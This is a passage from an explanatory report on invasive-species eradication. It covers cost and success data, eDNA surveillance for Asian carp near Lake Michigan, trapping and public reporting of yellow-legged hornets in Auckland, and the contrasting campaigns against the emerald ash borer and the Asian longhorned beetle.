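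The largest comparison, *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014), covers 672 programmes against 130 arthropod species, mostly insects, in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010. The size of the infested area again helped predict the outcome, as did how easy the species was to detect, how people detected it, and which part of a plant or other food source it fed on. Programmes also seemed more likely to succeed when control tools specific to the type of pest were available.

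Spending did not predict success. Tobin and colleagues found that costs depended largely on the size of the infestation, so expensive programmes often had difficult jobs. Rejmánek and Pitcairn had found a similar pattern in California, where crews had worked more hours on the infestations they had not eradicated than on those they had. Neither comparison shows that extra money is useless, because neither compares infestations of the same size and species with different budgets.

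### Cost and area

Larger eradications cost more in total but usually less per hectare. Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues found that the cost per unit area falls by about 10% each time the area doubles. Total cost therefore rises by 80% with each doubling (2 × 0.9 = 1.8), which means it grows roughly as the area to the power 0.85:

total cost ∝ A^0.85

Clearing an invasive species from an area ten times as large costs about seven times as much. This pattern holds approximately for mammals and land plants, over areas from small weed patches to much of a country, but costs for individual species can differ greatly from it. Removing ruddy ducks from Europe has cost much less than the pattern predicts for so large an area, and the few eradications of water plants have cost more than it predicts. The figures come mostly from successful removals, so they leave out money that agencies spent on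 failures.

In the Australian weed programmes, cost per hectare fell even more steeply as infestation size increased. Among the successful eradications with cost data, the smallest cost about A$18,000 a hectare, compared with A$2,664 for a 50-hectare infestation of bitterweed and A$225 for kochia. Total costs rose from about A$9,000 for the smallest to A$133,200 for bitterweed and A$494,600 for kochia. These comparisons are rough because Hester and colleagues had few cases and didn't adjust for inflation.

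There are several possible reasons for the fall in cost per hectare. Some costs, such as planning and research, don't depend much on area. A large infestation may also include more empty ground between patches, which crews have to search but not treat. Agencies may also spend too little on large infestations, so a low cost per hectare can reflect underfunding as well as efficiency. Two unfinished Australian programmes above 1,000 hectares had received an average of 2 hours' work per hectare, compared with 7 for kochia. Hester and colleagues conclude that more work per hectare might make eradication technically possible on such areas.

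New Zealand's campaigns to eradicate moths provide the clearest comparison of costs and benefits. *Eradication of invasive forest insects* (Brockerhoff, Liebhold and colleagues, 2010) reports that even limited infestations, the largest about 2,000 hectares, cost NZ$4–7 million to eradicate. It also gives official estimates of the economic damage each species would have done over 20 years. Dividing the damage by the cost gives a return to compare with the ratios on the Victorian curve.

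| Campaign | Cost (NZ$ million) | Estimated damage over 20 years (NZ$ million) | Damage avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum leaf skeletoniser, Mount Maunganui, 1997–98 | 4 | 101–142 | 25–36 |
| Hokkaido gypsy moth, 2003–05 | 6 | 3–291 | 0.5–49 |
| Fall webworm, 2003–06 | 7 | 19–83 | 3–12 |
| White-spotted tussock moth, 1996–98 | 12 | 25–177 | 2–15 |
| Painted apple moth, 1999–2006 | 65 | 58–356 | 0.9–5.5 |
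| Gum leaf skeletoniser, Auckland, 2003 (not attempted) | 120 (estimate) | 101–142 | 0.8–1.2 |

The gum leaf skeletoniser, whose caterpillars eat eucalyptus leaves, appears twice. Officials used the same damage estimate both times, but eradicating the Auckland infestation would have cost about 30 times as much because the moth had spread over a much larger area. They decided not to try. This is consistent with the invasion curve.

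The high estimated return on the first campaign assumes that eradicating the moth at Mount Maunganui would prevent 20 years of damage, but by 2003 the moth was in Auckland and nobody was going to remove it. New Zealand therefore probably received only part of the benefit. Such estimates need to allow for the chance that the species will come back.

Brockerhoff and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an exponential curve to these costs. Only the straight line includes the Auckland infestation, so the apparent shape of the relationship depends partly on an estimate for a campaign that never happened. The damage figures also omit some losses that have no market price, and including them would raise the returns.

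### The ratios on the diagram

The Victorian curve gives a return of 25 to 1 for eradication. Among the New Zealand campaigns, only the first against the gum leaf skeletoniser reaches that figure even at its lowest estimate. Such a return is therefore possible but not typical of these moth campaigns, and the estimates range so widely that a single number would be misleading.

The four Victorian ratios are suppositions that, according to Egawa and colleagues, follow the principle that prevention is better than cure. IPBES left them out because the strategies on the curve differ too much for a simple comparison. Prevention must cover many species, most of which would never have become a problem, while eradication deals with fewer and long-term control with fewer still. Eradication campaigns are also short and intense, whereas control requires continuing work with limited funds.

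A single success can exaggerate the return on early detection and response. Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, cite a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport. New Zealand removed it for about NZ$1.4 million, while the expected damage if the ants had established was at least NZ$318 million a year. The comparison leaves out the cost of searching for all the other species that never arrived. Cuthbert and colleagues present the case as pre-invasion spending, although removing a colony already in the country would count as post-invasion management under their definitions.

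IPBES still accepts the general direction of the ratios. It expects cost-effectiveness to decline as an invasion progresses, when social and ecological benefits are counted as well as money. This is easier to defend than the ratios themselves, but an agency can't use it to work out how much more to spend on prevention than on eradication.

### What delay costs

Cuthbert and colleagues also used InvaCost, a public database of published costs, to estimate that delays in managing invasive species had added about US$1.2 trillion to their cost worldwide since 1960. After removing predicted costs and poorly documented ones, they were left with $1,131 billion in damage and $95 billion in management spending, both in 2017 dollars. For each species in each country, they compared the first year with a recorded damage cost to the first year with a recorded management cost. The average gap was 10.7 years.

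Cuthbert and colleagues estimated the cost of that gap using a model that Ahmed and others had published in 2021. In the model, damage costs grow at some initial rate towards a ceiling, and management reduces them with a fixed efficiency. They fitted the model to yearly global totals to estimate these quantities, and found that each dollar of management prevented $53.50 of damage. They then compared different starting dates for management.

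| Scenario, 1960–2020 | Added cost of delay (US$ billion) | Total cost (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate management | 0 | 1,449 |
| Management after 10.7 years | 1,247 | 2,697 |
| No management | 3,424 | 4,873 |

The baseline is hard to justify because the researchers treat the historical record as showing what happens under immediate management, yet they took the 10.7-year delay from the same record. Their delayed scenario costs more than twice as much as the damage and management spending they found in the database. The $1.2 trillion is better understood as an illustration of how costs can grow in such a model than as a measurement of money lost.

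The model also treats the world's invasions as if they followed a single curve. Yearly damage totals can rise because species spread, because new species arrive, or because more people study the costs. In a separate regression across countries and decades, Cuthbert and colleagues found no significant relationship between damage costs and the time since management began. This result doesn't support the trillion-dollar figure, but it doesn't show that delay is harmless either, since countries tend to spend more where damage is worse.

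The database has large gaps. Only 83 of its 204 countries have any recorded management costs, and countries with more published sources have higher recorded damage. The results also depend heavily on which entries count as reliable. Including the predicted and less reliable costs raises total damage from $1,131 billion to $5,119 billion. Cuthbert and colleagues warn against treating the totals as exact.

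Ahmed, Haubrock and colleagues, some of whom helped build InvaCost, list further problems in *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs* (2023). Wealthy countries have more property to damage and more researchers to report it, and there is no fully satisfactory way to price the loss of a native species. They still consider the database much better than what came before it. They give the example of an earlier, widely cited estimate that the Formosan termite costs nearly $40 billion a year worldwide. It began as an unsupported figure of $60 million for Hawaii in 1985, which other writers extrapolated first to the United States and then to the world.

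### How damage follows numbers

Even if an invader's numbers follow an S-shaped curve, the damage may not. Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting future damage costs of non-native species*, examined five introduced mammals in Japan, a country with unusually detailed cost records. They assumed logistic growth, with z as the population density relative to its ceiling:

z(t) = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)e^(−αt))

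Here γ is the ceiling divided by the initial density, and α is the rate at which damage builds up under the usual level of management. They then linked density to accumulated damage with a formula that can produce several different curves.

The five species fell into two groups. For coypus and raccoons, costs rose with density, but more slowly at high densities. For Pallas's squirrels, small Indian mongooses and masked palm civets, costs stayed minimal until density passed a threshold, then rose steeply. An agency that waits for damage before acting against a species in the second group will start when the population is already dense.

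In the model, costs began to surge 40 to 80 years after the first record of a species, and 90% of the expected long-term damage typically followed within 10 to 20 years. This is a useful warning about invaders that look harmless, but the researchers assumed logistic growth from the start, so it isn't evidence that the populations grew in an S shape. They describe their projections to 2050 as maximum estimates, since people may manage the animals more intensively as damage increases.

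The Japanese curves may not apply to the same animals elsewhere. Strayer (2020) argues in *Non-native species have multiple abundance–impact curves* that the relationship between numbers and damage depends on the invaded ecosystem as well as the species. Models of zebra mussels and their relatives, for example, produce different curves in different waters. A manager therefore can't safely use a damage threshold from one country in another.

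### The cases missing from the records

All the comparisons of eradication campaigns are subject to selection bias. Agencies don't usually attempt eradications that look hopeless, and those they pass over aren't counted as failures. The gum leaf skeletoniser infestation in Auckland is unusual because a cost estimate was published even though the decision was not to act. If agencies had tried to eradicate every large infestation, the success rate for large ones would probably be lower, and the effect of size stronger, than in the data sets.

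Some small infestations would have died out without treatment, as some of Berlin's foreign trees and shrubs did. If a crew treats such a population, its disappearance will be recorded as a successful eradication. This could make small infestations look easier to eradicate even if the treatment had no effect. Nobody has measured this bias by leaving a random selection of new pests untreated, since they could spread, so its size is unknown.

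The effect of publicity on the results is less clear. Britain's successful campaign against coypus is well documented, but little has been published about its failed attempt to eradicate American mink on a similar scale. On the other hand, Pluess and colleagues cite the ecologist Daniel Simberloff's view that successes often go unnoticed while failures attract attention. They tried to reduce the problem by asking plant protection agencies for unpublished cases, but agencies may not remember or report all their campaigns equally well.

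A declaration of success can also be wrong. If James Carey and his colleagues are right that some of California's fruit flies survived the campaigns against them, those campaigns should be counted as failures.

These biases don't all act in the same direction, and they make the exact success rates unreliable. The finding that smaller infestations are easier to eradicate is better supported. It appears in data on Californian weeds and in two large international data sets, and it makes sense because crews have less ground to search and fewer places to miss.

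### Small is not the same as quick

In the campaign records, acting "early" mostly means acting while an infestation is small. A prompt response to a large infestation may be less likely to succeed than a slower response to a small one.

Pluess and colleagues also tried a statistical model with reaction time as the only factor, and it scored slightly worse than a model with no factors. Leaving out size matters because, if speed works by keeping infestations small, a model that includes size would hide the benefit of speed. Reaction time more likely showed no benefit because infestations already differ enormously in size when people find them, and a delay of a few months usually changes their size by less than those differences.

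In the previous section's example of steady spread, finding the species five years earlier helps more than responding a year faster. If someone finds it in year 5 but the campaign starts a year late, crews face about 312 square kilometres. If someone finds it in year 10 and the campaign starts at once, they face 867.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the population grows. A population that doubles every year will be twice as large after a year's delay, but one that doubles every month will be about 4,000 times as large if nothing limits its growth. Most of the campaigns in the 136-case data set began within a year, so their average result is a poor guide to how long an agency can safely wait.

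## Finding the first individuals: DNA traces, sentinel sites and public reports

Surveillance can miss an invader that is present or report one that is absent. Both errors are hard to avoid when an invader is rare, because a small population leaves few signs and nearly every place searched has no invaders. Agencies can look for DNA in the environment, monitor traps and plants where new arrivals are likely, and ask the public to report anything unusual. Any of these methods can bring detection forward by years, but they are prone to different errors.

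### Looking for carp DNA near Lake Michigan

Silver carp and bighead carp are Asian fish that Americans imported in the early 1970s for fish farms and sewage ponds. They escaped and are now abundant in the Illinois River, which connects to Lake Michigan through Chicago's waterways. The Invasive Carp Regional Coordinating Committee (ICRCC, 2026) puts the front of the population about 50 miles from the lake. An electric barrier in a ship canal lies between the fish and the lake.

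Nets and electrofishing, which stuns fish with an electric current, rarely find these carp when only a few are present. So since 2009, agencies have also tested the water on the lake side of the barrier for environmental DNA (eDNA), which fish shed in skin cells and faeces and when they spawn.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Quality Assurance Project Plan* (2026) describes how to test water for DNA from silver and bighead carp. A crew of at least three disinfects the boat before launching it. At each sampling point, one person puts on new gloves and fills five 50-millilitre tubes from the top two inches of water, where floating organic matter collects. The crew keeps the tubes dark and on ice. Within 24 hours, technicians spin them in a centrifuge, pour off the water and preserve the remaining material in alcohol. A laboratory then extracts the DNA and runs a polymerase chain reaction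 (PCR), which makes many copies of a chosen stretch of DNA if that stretch is present. The laboratory uses one test for each species and one that responds to either.

Five tubes hold a quarter of a litre, so most samples contain no carp DNA even when carp are around. At sites on the upper Mississippi where tagged fish showed that both species were present, between 0 and 19% of samples tested positive, depending on the place and month. If each sample has an independent chance p of detecting the fish, the chance that n samples all miss it is:

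(1 − p)^n

The service's minimum for early detection is 80 samples per site, at a density of one per hectare. If p is 5%, all 80 samples will miss the fish about 2% of the time. If p is 1%, they will all miss it 45% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 300 samples. Real miss rates are probably higher, because samples from one trip share the same conditions. DNA breaks down faster in warm water, high flow dilutes it, and stirred-up sediment can interfere with the PCR.

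All this takes a lot of labour. Crews took 1,040 samples, including 96 controls, on the lake side of the barrier in 2025, according to the ICRCC's *2025 Interim Summary Report* (2026). The samples from Lake Calumet and a nearby marina alone would have filled about 4,000 tubes.

### DNA without a living fish

A trace of carp DNA on a boat or glove can produce a false positive. To detect contamination, crews use a field blank, a sealed tube of tap water, for about every ten samples. They open the blank for ten seconds, close it and dip it in the water alongside the sample tubes. If a blank tests positive, the service discards all the results between the clean blanks on either side of it. The laboratory also runs its own controls. Methods still differ between laboratories, and *Best practice guidelines for targeted environmental DNA-based proficiency testing in non-regulatory contexts* (2026)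 recommends regular independent tests of laboratories' performance.

Blanks can't rule out that carp DNA in the water came from a dead fish, a barge, bird droppings or sewage rather than a live carp. After several samples from the Chicago River tested positive in 2019, Kevin Irons of the Illinois Department of Natural Resources told WCMU (2019) that an earlier study had found carp DNA in the sewers around Chinatown, where people eat the fish. An independent review in 2011 concluded that the method was sound for detecting carp DNA but could not identify its source. The method also can't show how many fish there are.

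Agencies near Chicago used to respond automatically to repeated positive DNA results. Northern Public Radio's *No Asian Carp found in Lake Calumet after 3-day search* (2012) describes a search triggered by three consecutive rounds of positives. The search used commercial fishing crews, electrofishing boats and larger nets, and found no carp. Since 2013, positive results have not triggered an automatic response.

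About 1% of samples from Lake Calumet and the marina tested positive in both spring and autumn 2025, for a total of roughly eight positive samples that year. Two searches of two weeks each caught no live silver or bighead carp, and the agencies took no further action. In spring 2026, crews spent 70 hours electrofishing and set 88,000 yards of gill net, and again found none.

The ICRCC attributes the low, steady signal to DNA from several outside sources and believes there is no self-sustaining population above the barrier. This is reasonable, but a steady background makes real arrivals harder to notice, because a year with a few positives from a live carp would look like any other. All 100 samples from the control lake were negative in 2025, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If 1% of samples there also tested positive on average, all 100 would still be negative 37% of the time.

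A positive DNA sample from a new place gets more attention. The service sends the results to the affected state or tribe, then publishes them after five business days, or up to ten if the partner asks for a delay. The partner decides what to do and often starts by sampling again. After repeat sampling in Michigan's St. Joseph River, a state official thought live silver carp were probably not present (Outdoor News, 2023), but the state planned to keep monitoring.

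Retesting old samples for other species can also help. In the Milwaukee River basin, the service found one positive sample in spring 2021 and another that autumn, but none in the previous six years or in 2022. For *Placing environmental DNA monitoring for new detections into perspective* (2025), Erickson, DeHaan and colleagues retested the 2021 and 2022 samples for four fish already known from the river. They detected common carp in all four sampling rounds, gizzard shad in three, and burbot and grass carp in two.

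Each round involved hundreds of samples, yet one round missed gizzard shad, which is fairly common there. The researchers conclude that DNA from silver and bighead carp was at least as rare as grass carp DNA. That rules out an abundant population, but the DNA could have come from a few live fish or been brought in by a bird or barge.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when nearly all sites are empty. Suppose that an agency tests 1,000 sites and that the species occupies two of them. The test has 95% sensitivity, so it is positive at 95% of occupied sites, and 99% specificity, so it is negative at 99% of empty ones. On average, the results will be:

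| Result | Occupied sites (2) | Empty sites (998) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 988.0 |

Only 1.9 of the 11.9 positives, or 16%, are real. Negatives are much more reliable, since only about one in 10,000 sites that test negative is occupied.

Agencies usually confirm a positive before acting on it. If the agency retests the 12 or so positive sites, it can expect 1.8 real positives and 0.1 false ones, so 95% of the sites that test positive twice will be real positives. This takes only about 12 extra tests, but it raises the chance of missing an occupied site from 5% to about 10%.

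Retesting works this well only if the errors are independent. If half the false alarms come from a lasting source of DNA, such as a sewer, those sites will keep testing positive, and only about 26% of double positives will be true detections. Agencies therefore look for a different kind of evidence, ideally a live specimen.

However, failing to find a specimen may be only weak evidence that the species is absent. Suppose there is a 16% chance that carp are present, and that a netting search would catch one only 10% of the time if they were. One unsuccessful search lowers the probability to just under 15%, and twenty independent ones lower it to about 2%. The three-day search of Lake Calumet was therefore weak evidence, but many years of empty nets are much stronger evidence against a large population.

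The evidence an agency needs depends on what it plans to do. One positive DNA test can justify collecting more water samples, which is cheap and harmless, but poisoning a stretch of river requires much better evidence.

### Testing for many species at once

A PCR test for carp can't detect other invasive species. Metabarcoding can reveal unexpected invaders by sequencing a stretch of DNA that varies between species and comparing the results with a reference library. However, it can identify an invader only if the library includes that species, and DNA from common species may mask traces of a rare one.

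The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *USFWS Great Lakes Early Detection and Monitoring (EDM) Program Communications Plan* (2026) includes an example from Irving, New York, in which the laboratory identified 47 species from 11 water samples. One species, a European fish called the rudd, was on the service's watch list. Its DNA was in one sample.

Checking for many species also makes false alarms more likely. If a watch list has 100 absent species and the method wrongly reports each one in 0.1% of samples, nearly 10% of samples will produce at least one false alarm. The service therefore follows up a worrying match with a species-specific PCR test, if one exists.

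It can also be slow. The Irving sampling ended in October 2024, and the report is dated late March 2025. A five-month gap may do little harm over a northern winter, but it would remove much of the benefit of early detection if the species were breeding.

### Traps and sentinel plants

For some insects, a trap baited with a sex pheromone is much more practical than a DNA test. The trap contains a synthetic version of the scent that females release to attract males. It catches only males, so it can't detect a lone mated female until her sons emerge, but it can draw in males from a population too sparse to find by searching.

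The spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, is established in the north-eastern United States, and people carry its egg masses elsewhere when they move house. Liebhold and Kean (2018), in *Eradication and containment of non-native forest insects*, report that federal and state agencies set about 100,000 pheromone traps a year in areas the moth hasn't colonised. If a trap catches a moth, officials usually set more traps the next year to see whether a population has persisted and how far it extends. If one has persisted, they treat it in the third year.

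A false alarm here is usually a real moth that isn't part of a lasting population. Most newly arrived populations die out, so waiting a year avoids a lot of unnecessary spraying. The wait is an acceptable risk partly because females of the European strain can't fly.

Liebhold and Kean count 109 successful campaigns against this strain, 10 failures and 8 with unknown outcomes. Without it, the success rate for forest insects is 40%. Good lures probably explain part of the higher success rate against this strain, since agencies also use them to map infestations and check that they are gone, but the treatments for spongy moth are good too. In the 1880s, scientists in Massachusetts knew that female spongy moths attracted males by scent, but they couldn't synthesise the scent. The state gave up on eradication in 1900.

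Some pheromones are too unstable to use in a trap. During New Zealand's campaign against the painted apple moth, staff baited traps with live, laboratory-reared females. For fruit flies, agencies also use food baits, which attract both sexes but also many other insects that staff must sort out. They space these traps widely around ports, cities and orchards, then add more wherever they catch a fly.

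Where there is no good lure, inspectors can use sentinel plantings, which are groups of host plants that they check regularly for damage, often near a port or in a botanic garden. Countries can also plant their own tree species abroad to learn which foreign insects and diseases attack them before those pests arrive. Inspectors may miss insects that feed inside the wood. Much of the damage they find will have ordinary local causes, so a specialist has to identify what caused it.

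More traps find infestations sooner, but beyond some point they cost more than they save. A simple calculation shows why. Let d be the number of traps per square kilometre, c the yearly cost of a trap, λ the number of new infestations per square kilometre each year, and k the cost of eradicating one that covers a square kilometre. Suppose that each infestation goes unnoticed until it covers the average area per trap, 1/d, and that eradication cost rises as area to the power 0.85, as in the records of past campaigns. The yearly cost per square kilometre is then:

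C(d) = cd + λk(1/d)^0.85

With one new infestation a year in 1,000 square kilometres, traps at $50 each and k at $100,000, the totals are:

| Traps in 1,000 km² | Area when found (km²) | Trapping cost | Eradication cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4 | $12,500 | $325,000 | $337,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | $200,000 | $31,000 | $231,000 |

The total is lowest at about 1,300 traps. If four times as many infestations arrived, the best density would roughly double.

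This leaves out how fast the infestation grows. In a fuller model of the spongy moth, Bogich and colleagues (2008, *To sample or eradicate?*) found that growth rate had the largest influence on trap density. Slow-growing infestations needed few traps because they stay small and cheap to eradicate, and very fast-growing ones needed few because they soon become easy to detect. The best trap density was highest for infestations with moderate growth, which are neither cheap to eradicate nor easy to detect.

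Two US states were using far more traps than the number that minimises the cost of detection and eradication in the model. Bogich and colleagues suggest that the agencies may have been averse to risk. The extra traps may be justified, because the model assumes that agencies will eventually find and remove every isolated population. An agency that fears losing control of one has a reason to pay for more traps.

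### Reports from the public

Two male yellow-legged hornets, an Asian species that hunts honeybees, turned up in Auckland, New Zealand, in 2025. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Public urged to look out for hornets in Auckland* reports that on 17 October biosecurity officers removed a nest that a queen had started in the suburb of Glenfield. She was the first queen found in the country, and officials asked the public to look for more.

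Inside Government's *Hornet warning for Auckland's North Shore* reports more than 1,000 notifications from the public early in the response, when officers had confirmed four queens. By late January 2026, there had been 10,270 notifications and 45 queens, according to RNZ's *More yellow-legged hornet queens found in Auckland* (2026), but only a small number of the notifications were of hornets. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Situation update* (2026), from the following spring, puts the totals at more than 18,200 notifications, 77 queens and 133 nests.

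Even if each of those queens and nests had come from a separate public report, only about one report in 87 would have led to a find. The real share must be lower, because staff found many of them by searching on foot. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Push to eliminate hornets intensifies* describes ground searches at more than 2,100 properties. Somewhat more of the reports could have been correct, since several neighbours may report hornets from the same nest.

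Such a high error rate is tolerable because most reports are quick to check. If staff spent ten minutes on each, 18,200 reports would take about 3,000 hours, far less than visiting that many gardens. Officials ask for a photograph where it is safe to take one, but a photograph alone can't confirm a hornet. Kiwifruit Vine Health, a growers' organisation, warned in its update *Yellow-legged hornet* (2025) that some people had reposted published pictures and claimed new finds in other regions.

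The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Biosecurity New Zealand expands hornet search* reports that staff were checking 142 traps every day but had so far caught nothing, even though they had set the traps where people had already found female hornets. Staff later fitted radio trackers to captured hornets. They also monitored beehives, which act as sentinel sites because hornets hunt there.

In September 2026, the New Zealand Government's *Hornets’ eradication response enters crucial phase* (2026) reported that nobody had seen a hornet since April, but any surviving queens would have been hibernating over the winter. The country needs two years of surveillance without a find before it can declare eradication. In August, researchers prepared to test Auckland's streams for hornet DNA. *Using DNA clues to trace invasive hornets* (Ilanko, 2026) reports that this is the first use of environmental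 DNA (eDNA) in a New Zealand response to an invading insect. Hornets don't live in water, but their cells can wash into it, so a positive test could show searchers which neighbourhood to examine.

Public reports are most useful for detecting large, distinctive species in places where many people live. People are much more likely to notice a hornet in a suburban garden than a small mussel under a remote jetty. Professionals also find invasive species by chance. In November 2024, a US crew surveying fish and bottom-dwelling animals in Sandusky Bay, Ohio, noticed a colony of water lettuce, an invasive floating plant that nobody had recorded there.

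### Dividing a surveillance budget

An agency can search many places lightly or a few places thoroughly. Suppose it can make 1,000 visits a year, and each visit to an occupied site has a 30% chance of finding the species. There are 100 sites near ports, each with a 1% chance of being occupied, and 900 sites elsewhere, each with a 0.1% chance. On average, 1.9 sites are occupied.

| Plan | Expected finds if the risk estimates are right | Expected finds if risk is equal everywhere |
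|---|---|---|
| One visit to every site | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Ten visits to each port site | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Seven visits to each port site, one visit to 300 others | 1.01 | 0.35 |

Each repeat visit to a site adds less than the one before. After seven visits, another visit to a port site adds less than a first visit somewhere else, so the mixed plan finds slightly more than the ports-only plan. It also does better if the agency is wrong about where the species will arrive. If risk is equal everywhere, though, spreading the visits evenly works best.

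The agency should also consider the consequences of detecting an invasion late at each site. A remote site with a low chance of invasion may be worth visiting if an infestation could spread from it into a large area that crews can't easily treat.

Public reports can provide much of the broad, low-intensity surveillance for conspicuous species, which leaves more money for traps, DNA sampling and inspections where people are unlikely to notice an invader. How narrowly to focus that money depends on how the species travels. Traps around ports suit an insect that arrives in cargo, but they would miss many spongy moths, whose eggs can reach any suburb on a family's garden furniture.

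## Two tree-killing beetles: what an earlier find is worth

The emerald ash borer and the Asian longhorned beetle probably both reached North America in wooden crates and pallets from Asia. Their larvae tunnel into living trees and kill them. Agencies have eradicated the longhorned beetle from Chicago, New York City, Toronto and several other places. The United States never cleared the ash borer from any quarantined area, and the insect has killed tens of millions of trees.

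Each beetle had probably been present for about ten years before anyone noticed it, so earlier detection probably doesn't explain the difference between the two cases.

### How the ash borer went unrecognised

Ash trees around Detroit were dying for several years before anyone identified the cause. According to *Invasive Forest Pests* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), observers blamed a native borer and a disease called ash yellows. Michigan's natural resources department was monitoring state forests, but the beetle was in the suburbs. Agricultural inspectors looked at trees in autumn, after the adults had stopped flying, and missed the small exit holes. In June 2002, state and university officials realised that a foreign insect was responsible and sent a specimen to an expert in Slovakia, who identified it. Canadian officials confirmed the beetle's presence in Windsor,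 Ontario, that August.

*Dendrochronological reconstruction of the epicentre and early spread of emerald ash borer* (Siegert, McCullough and colleagues, 2014) later used tree rings to work out how long the beetle had been in south-eastern Michigan. The researchers took cores from dead, declining and healthy-looking ash trees across 1.5 million hectares. Trees in the same area tend to have wide and narrow rings in the same years, so matching a dead tree's rings to those of its neighbours shows when it stopped growing. The beetle had killed trees as early as 1997. Since it needs time to multiply before it kills a tree, the researchers concluded that it was established by the early to mid-1990s at the latest.

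The dates also showed how the beetle spread. The zone of dying ash advanced 3.84 km a year from 1998 to 2001, then 12.97 km a year until 2003 as satellite colonies merged with it. Beetles, some carried by people, started about seven new satellite colonies each year after jumps averaging 24.5 km.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an earlier find would have helped. If the zone started from a point in 1998 and spread evenly in all directions, it covered about 185 square kilometres in 2000 and 1,900 in 2002. Recognising the beetle two years sooner would have cut the main zone by 90%. But by then there would already have been about 15 satellites, and beetles living in healthy-looking trees beyond the dead ones.

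### Why the United States gave up its ash borer quarantine

Michigan quarantined five counties in July 2002, but the infestation already extended well beyond them. Federal limits on moving ash wood between states followed in October 2003, eight months after Ohio found the beetle. By then, infested nurseries had supplied ash trees to new housing developments in the Midwest.

The federal plan was to eradicate the beetle in Ohio and Indiana and contain it in Michigan. Crews felled hundreds of thousands of trees, mainly in outlying colonies and along the edges of the infestation. By early 2006 the infested area exceeded 40,000 square miles (about 104,000 square kilometres), and the beetle had killed an estimated 15 million trees. Indiana stopped requiring or funding tree removal because it didn't think it was working. Ohio lacked federal money and limited removal to the most distant outliers.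 In fiscal 2005 the programme received only about half of what its managers said they needed, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or was never properly tried.

The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) ended the domestic quarantine for emerald ash borer in January 2021. *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (APHIS, 2020) explains why. By 2018 the quarantine had grown from 13 counties to more than 1,100, over a quarter of the area of the 48 contiguous states. Some of that growth came from finding old infestations with a better trap, developed in 2007. The rules also covered only interstate commerce, so they didn't apply to campers carrying their own firewood. APHIS wanted to spend the money on biological control and other work instead.

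Only 25 of the 146 public comments supported the proposal as written. Some western respondents argued that the beetle was unlikely to cross the mountains unless people carried it. APHIS accepted that the beetle might reach western states sooner without the federal rules, but said the added risk was hard to quantify.

The size of the quarantined area shows that the rules failed to stop the beetle, but not how much they slowed it. Even a modest delay could have been valuable. APHIS estimated that ending the rules would save businesses at most $28 million a year. By comparison, *Identification of potential insect ecological interactions using a metabarcoding approach* (2025) cites yearly costs of about $850 million in local government spending and $380 million in lost property value. Much of that cost arose in places the beetle had already reached, where a quarantine could no longer help.

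The emerald ash borer has spread to 38 states, as far west as Oregon, and six Canadian provinces, according to TurfNet's *Invasive emerald ash borer continues its cross country trek* (2026). It often kills more than 99% of ash trees within six to ten years of arriving.

Biological control of the borer relies on four species of tiny parasitic wasp. According to APHIS's *PPQ 2025 Annual Report*, the programme has released more than 9 million of them in 491 counties. Field evaluations suggest that the wasps and other natural enemies are protecting ash saplings, which could help ash woods regrow where the mature trees have died. But the wasps can't establish ahead of the borer, because they breed inside it.

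### The longhorned beetle's mixed record

In August 1996 a homeowner in Brooklyn noticed holes in one of his trees and suspected vandals. Officials found that the Asian longhorned beetle had made them. It had probably been infesting New York's trees since the mid-1980s. Port inspectors had already intercepted the species, but nobody had surveyed the city's trees for it.

Eradication crews cut down and chip infested trees, restrict the movement of wood, and often cut down or treat other likely host trees nearby. APHIS (2026) gives the American dates below, and *A safety rule approach to surveillance and eradication of biological invasions* (Yemshanov, Haight and colleagues, 2017) gives the Toronto dates.

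| Area | Found | Declared free |
|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn and Queens, New York | 1996 | 2019 |
| Chicago area, Illinois | 1998 | 2008 |
| Hudson County, New Jersey | 2002 | 2008 |
| Toronto, Ontario | 2003 | 2013 |
| Union and Middlesex Counties, New Jersey | 2004 | 2013 |
| Boston area, Massachusetts | 2010 | 2014 |

Canada found a second infestation, in Mississauga next to Toronto, in 2013, and declared it eradicated in 2020. Four American campaigns continue.

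| Active area | Trees removed since the start | Trees surveyed, fiscal 2025 | Infested trees found, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester County, Massachusetts (found 2008) | 36,263 | 173,047 | 0 |
| Long Island, New York (found soon after Brooklyn) | 8,848 | 72,574 | 4 |
| Clermont County, Ohio (found 2011) | 118,460 | 250,803 | 37 |
| South Carolina (found 2020) | 26,292 | 85,538 | 777 |

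Crews in Worcester did most of their felling early. *Colonization of Three Maple Species by Asian Longhorned Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis* reports that over 33,000 trees had been removed by December 2013. Since then, crews there have mostly searched for the few infested trees that remain. The South Carolina campaign is at a much earlier stage, and in August 2025 crews found a satellite infestation 15 to 20 miles east of the core.

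In 2006 GAO expected the beetle to be eradicated from Illinois, New Jersey and New York, the only states where it was then known. Managers thought they could finish by 2014 with about $48 million a year, or by 2020 with $30 million a year. They estimated that finishing sooner would save federal, state and city governments a total of about $111 million. Earlier budget cuts had meant that only 17,570 trees were treated in New York, instead of a planned 143,000. Illinois and New Jersey are now free of the beetle, but New York is not. When APHIS declared Boston free, it also added 28 square miles to the Long Island quarantine, according to Nursery Management's *ALB eradicated from Boston*. In July 2026 APHIS released 7.4 square miles from that quarantine.

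The 2006 forecast covered only known infestations, but the beetle was probably already in Worcester and Ohio, undetected. In *Tracking the push towards extinction*, Trotter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) modeled the American campaigns and assumed that each infestation began ten years before crews detected it. This assumption fits APHIS's tree-ring analyses and dates the start of the Worcester infestation to about 1998 and Ohio's to about 2001.

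### The same delay, but very different areas

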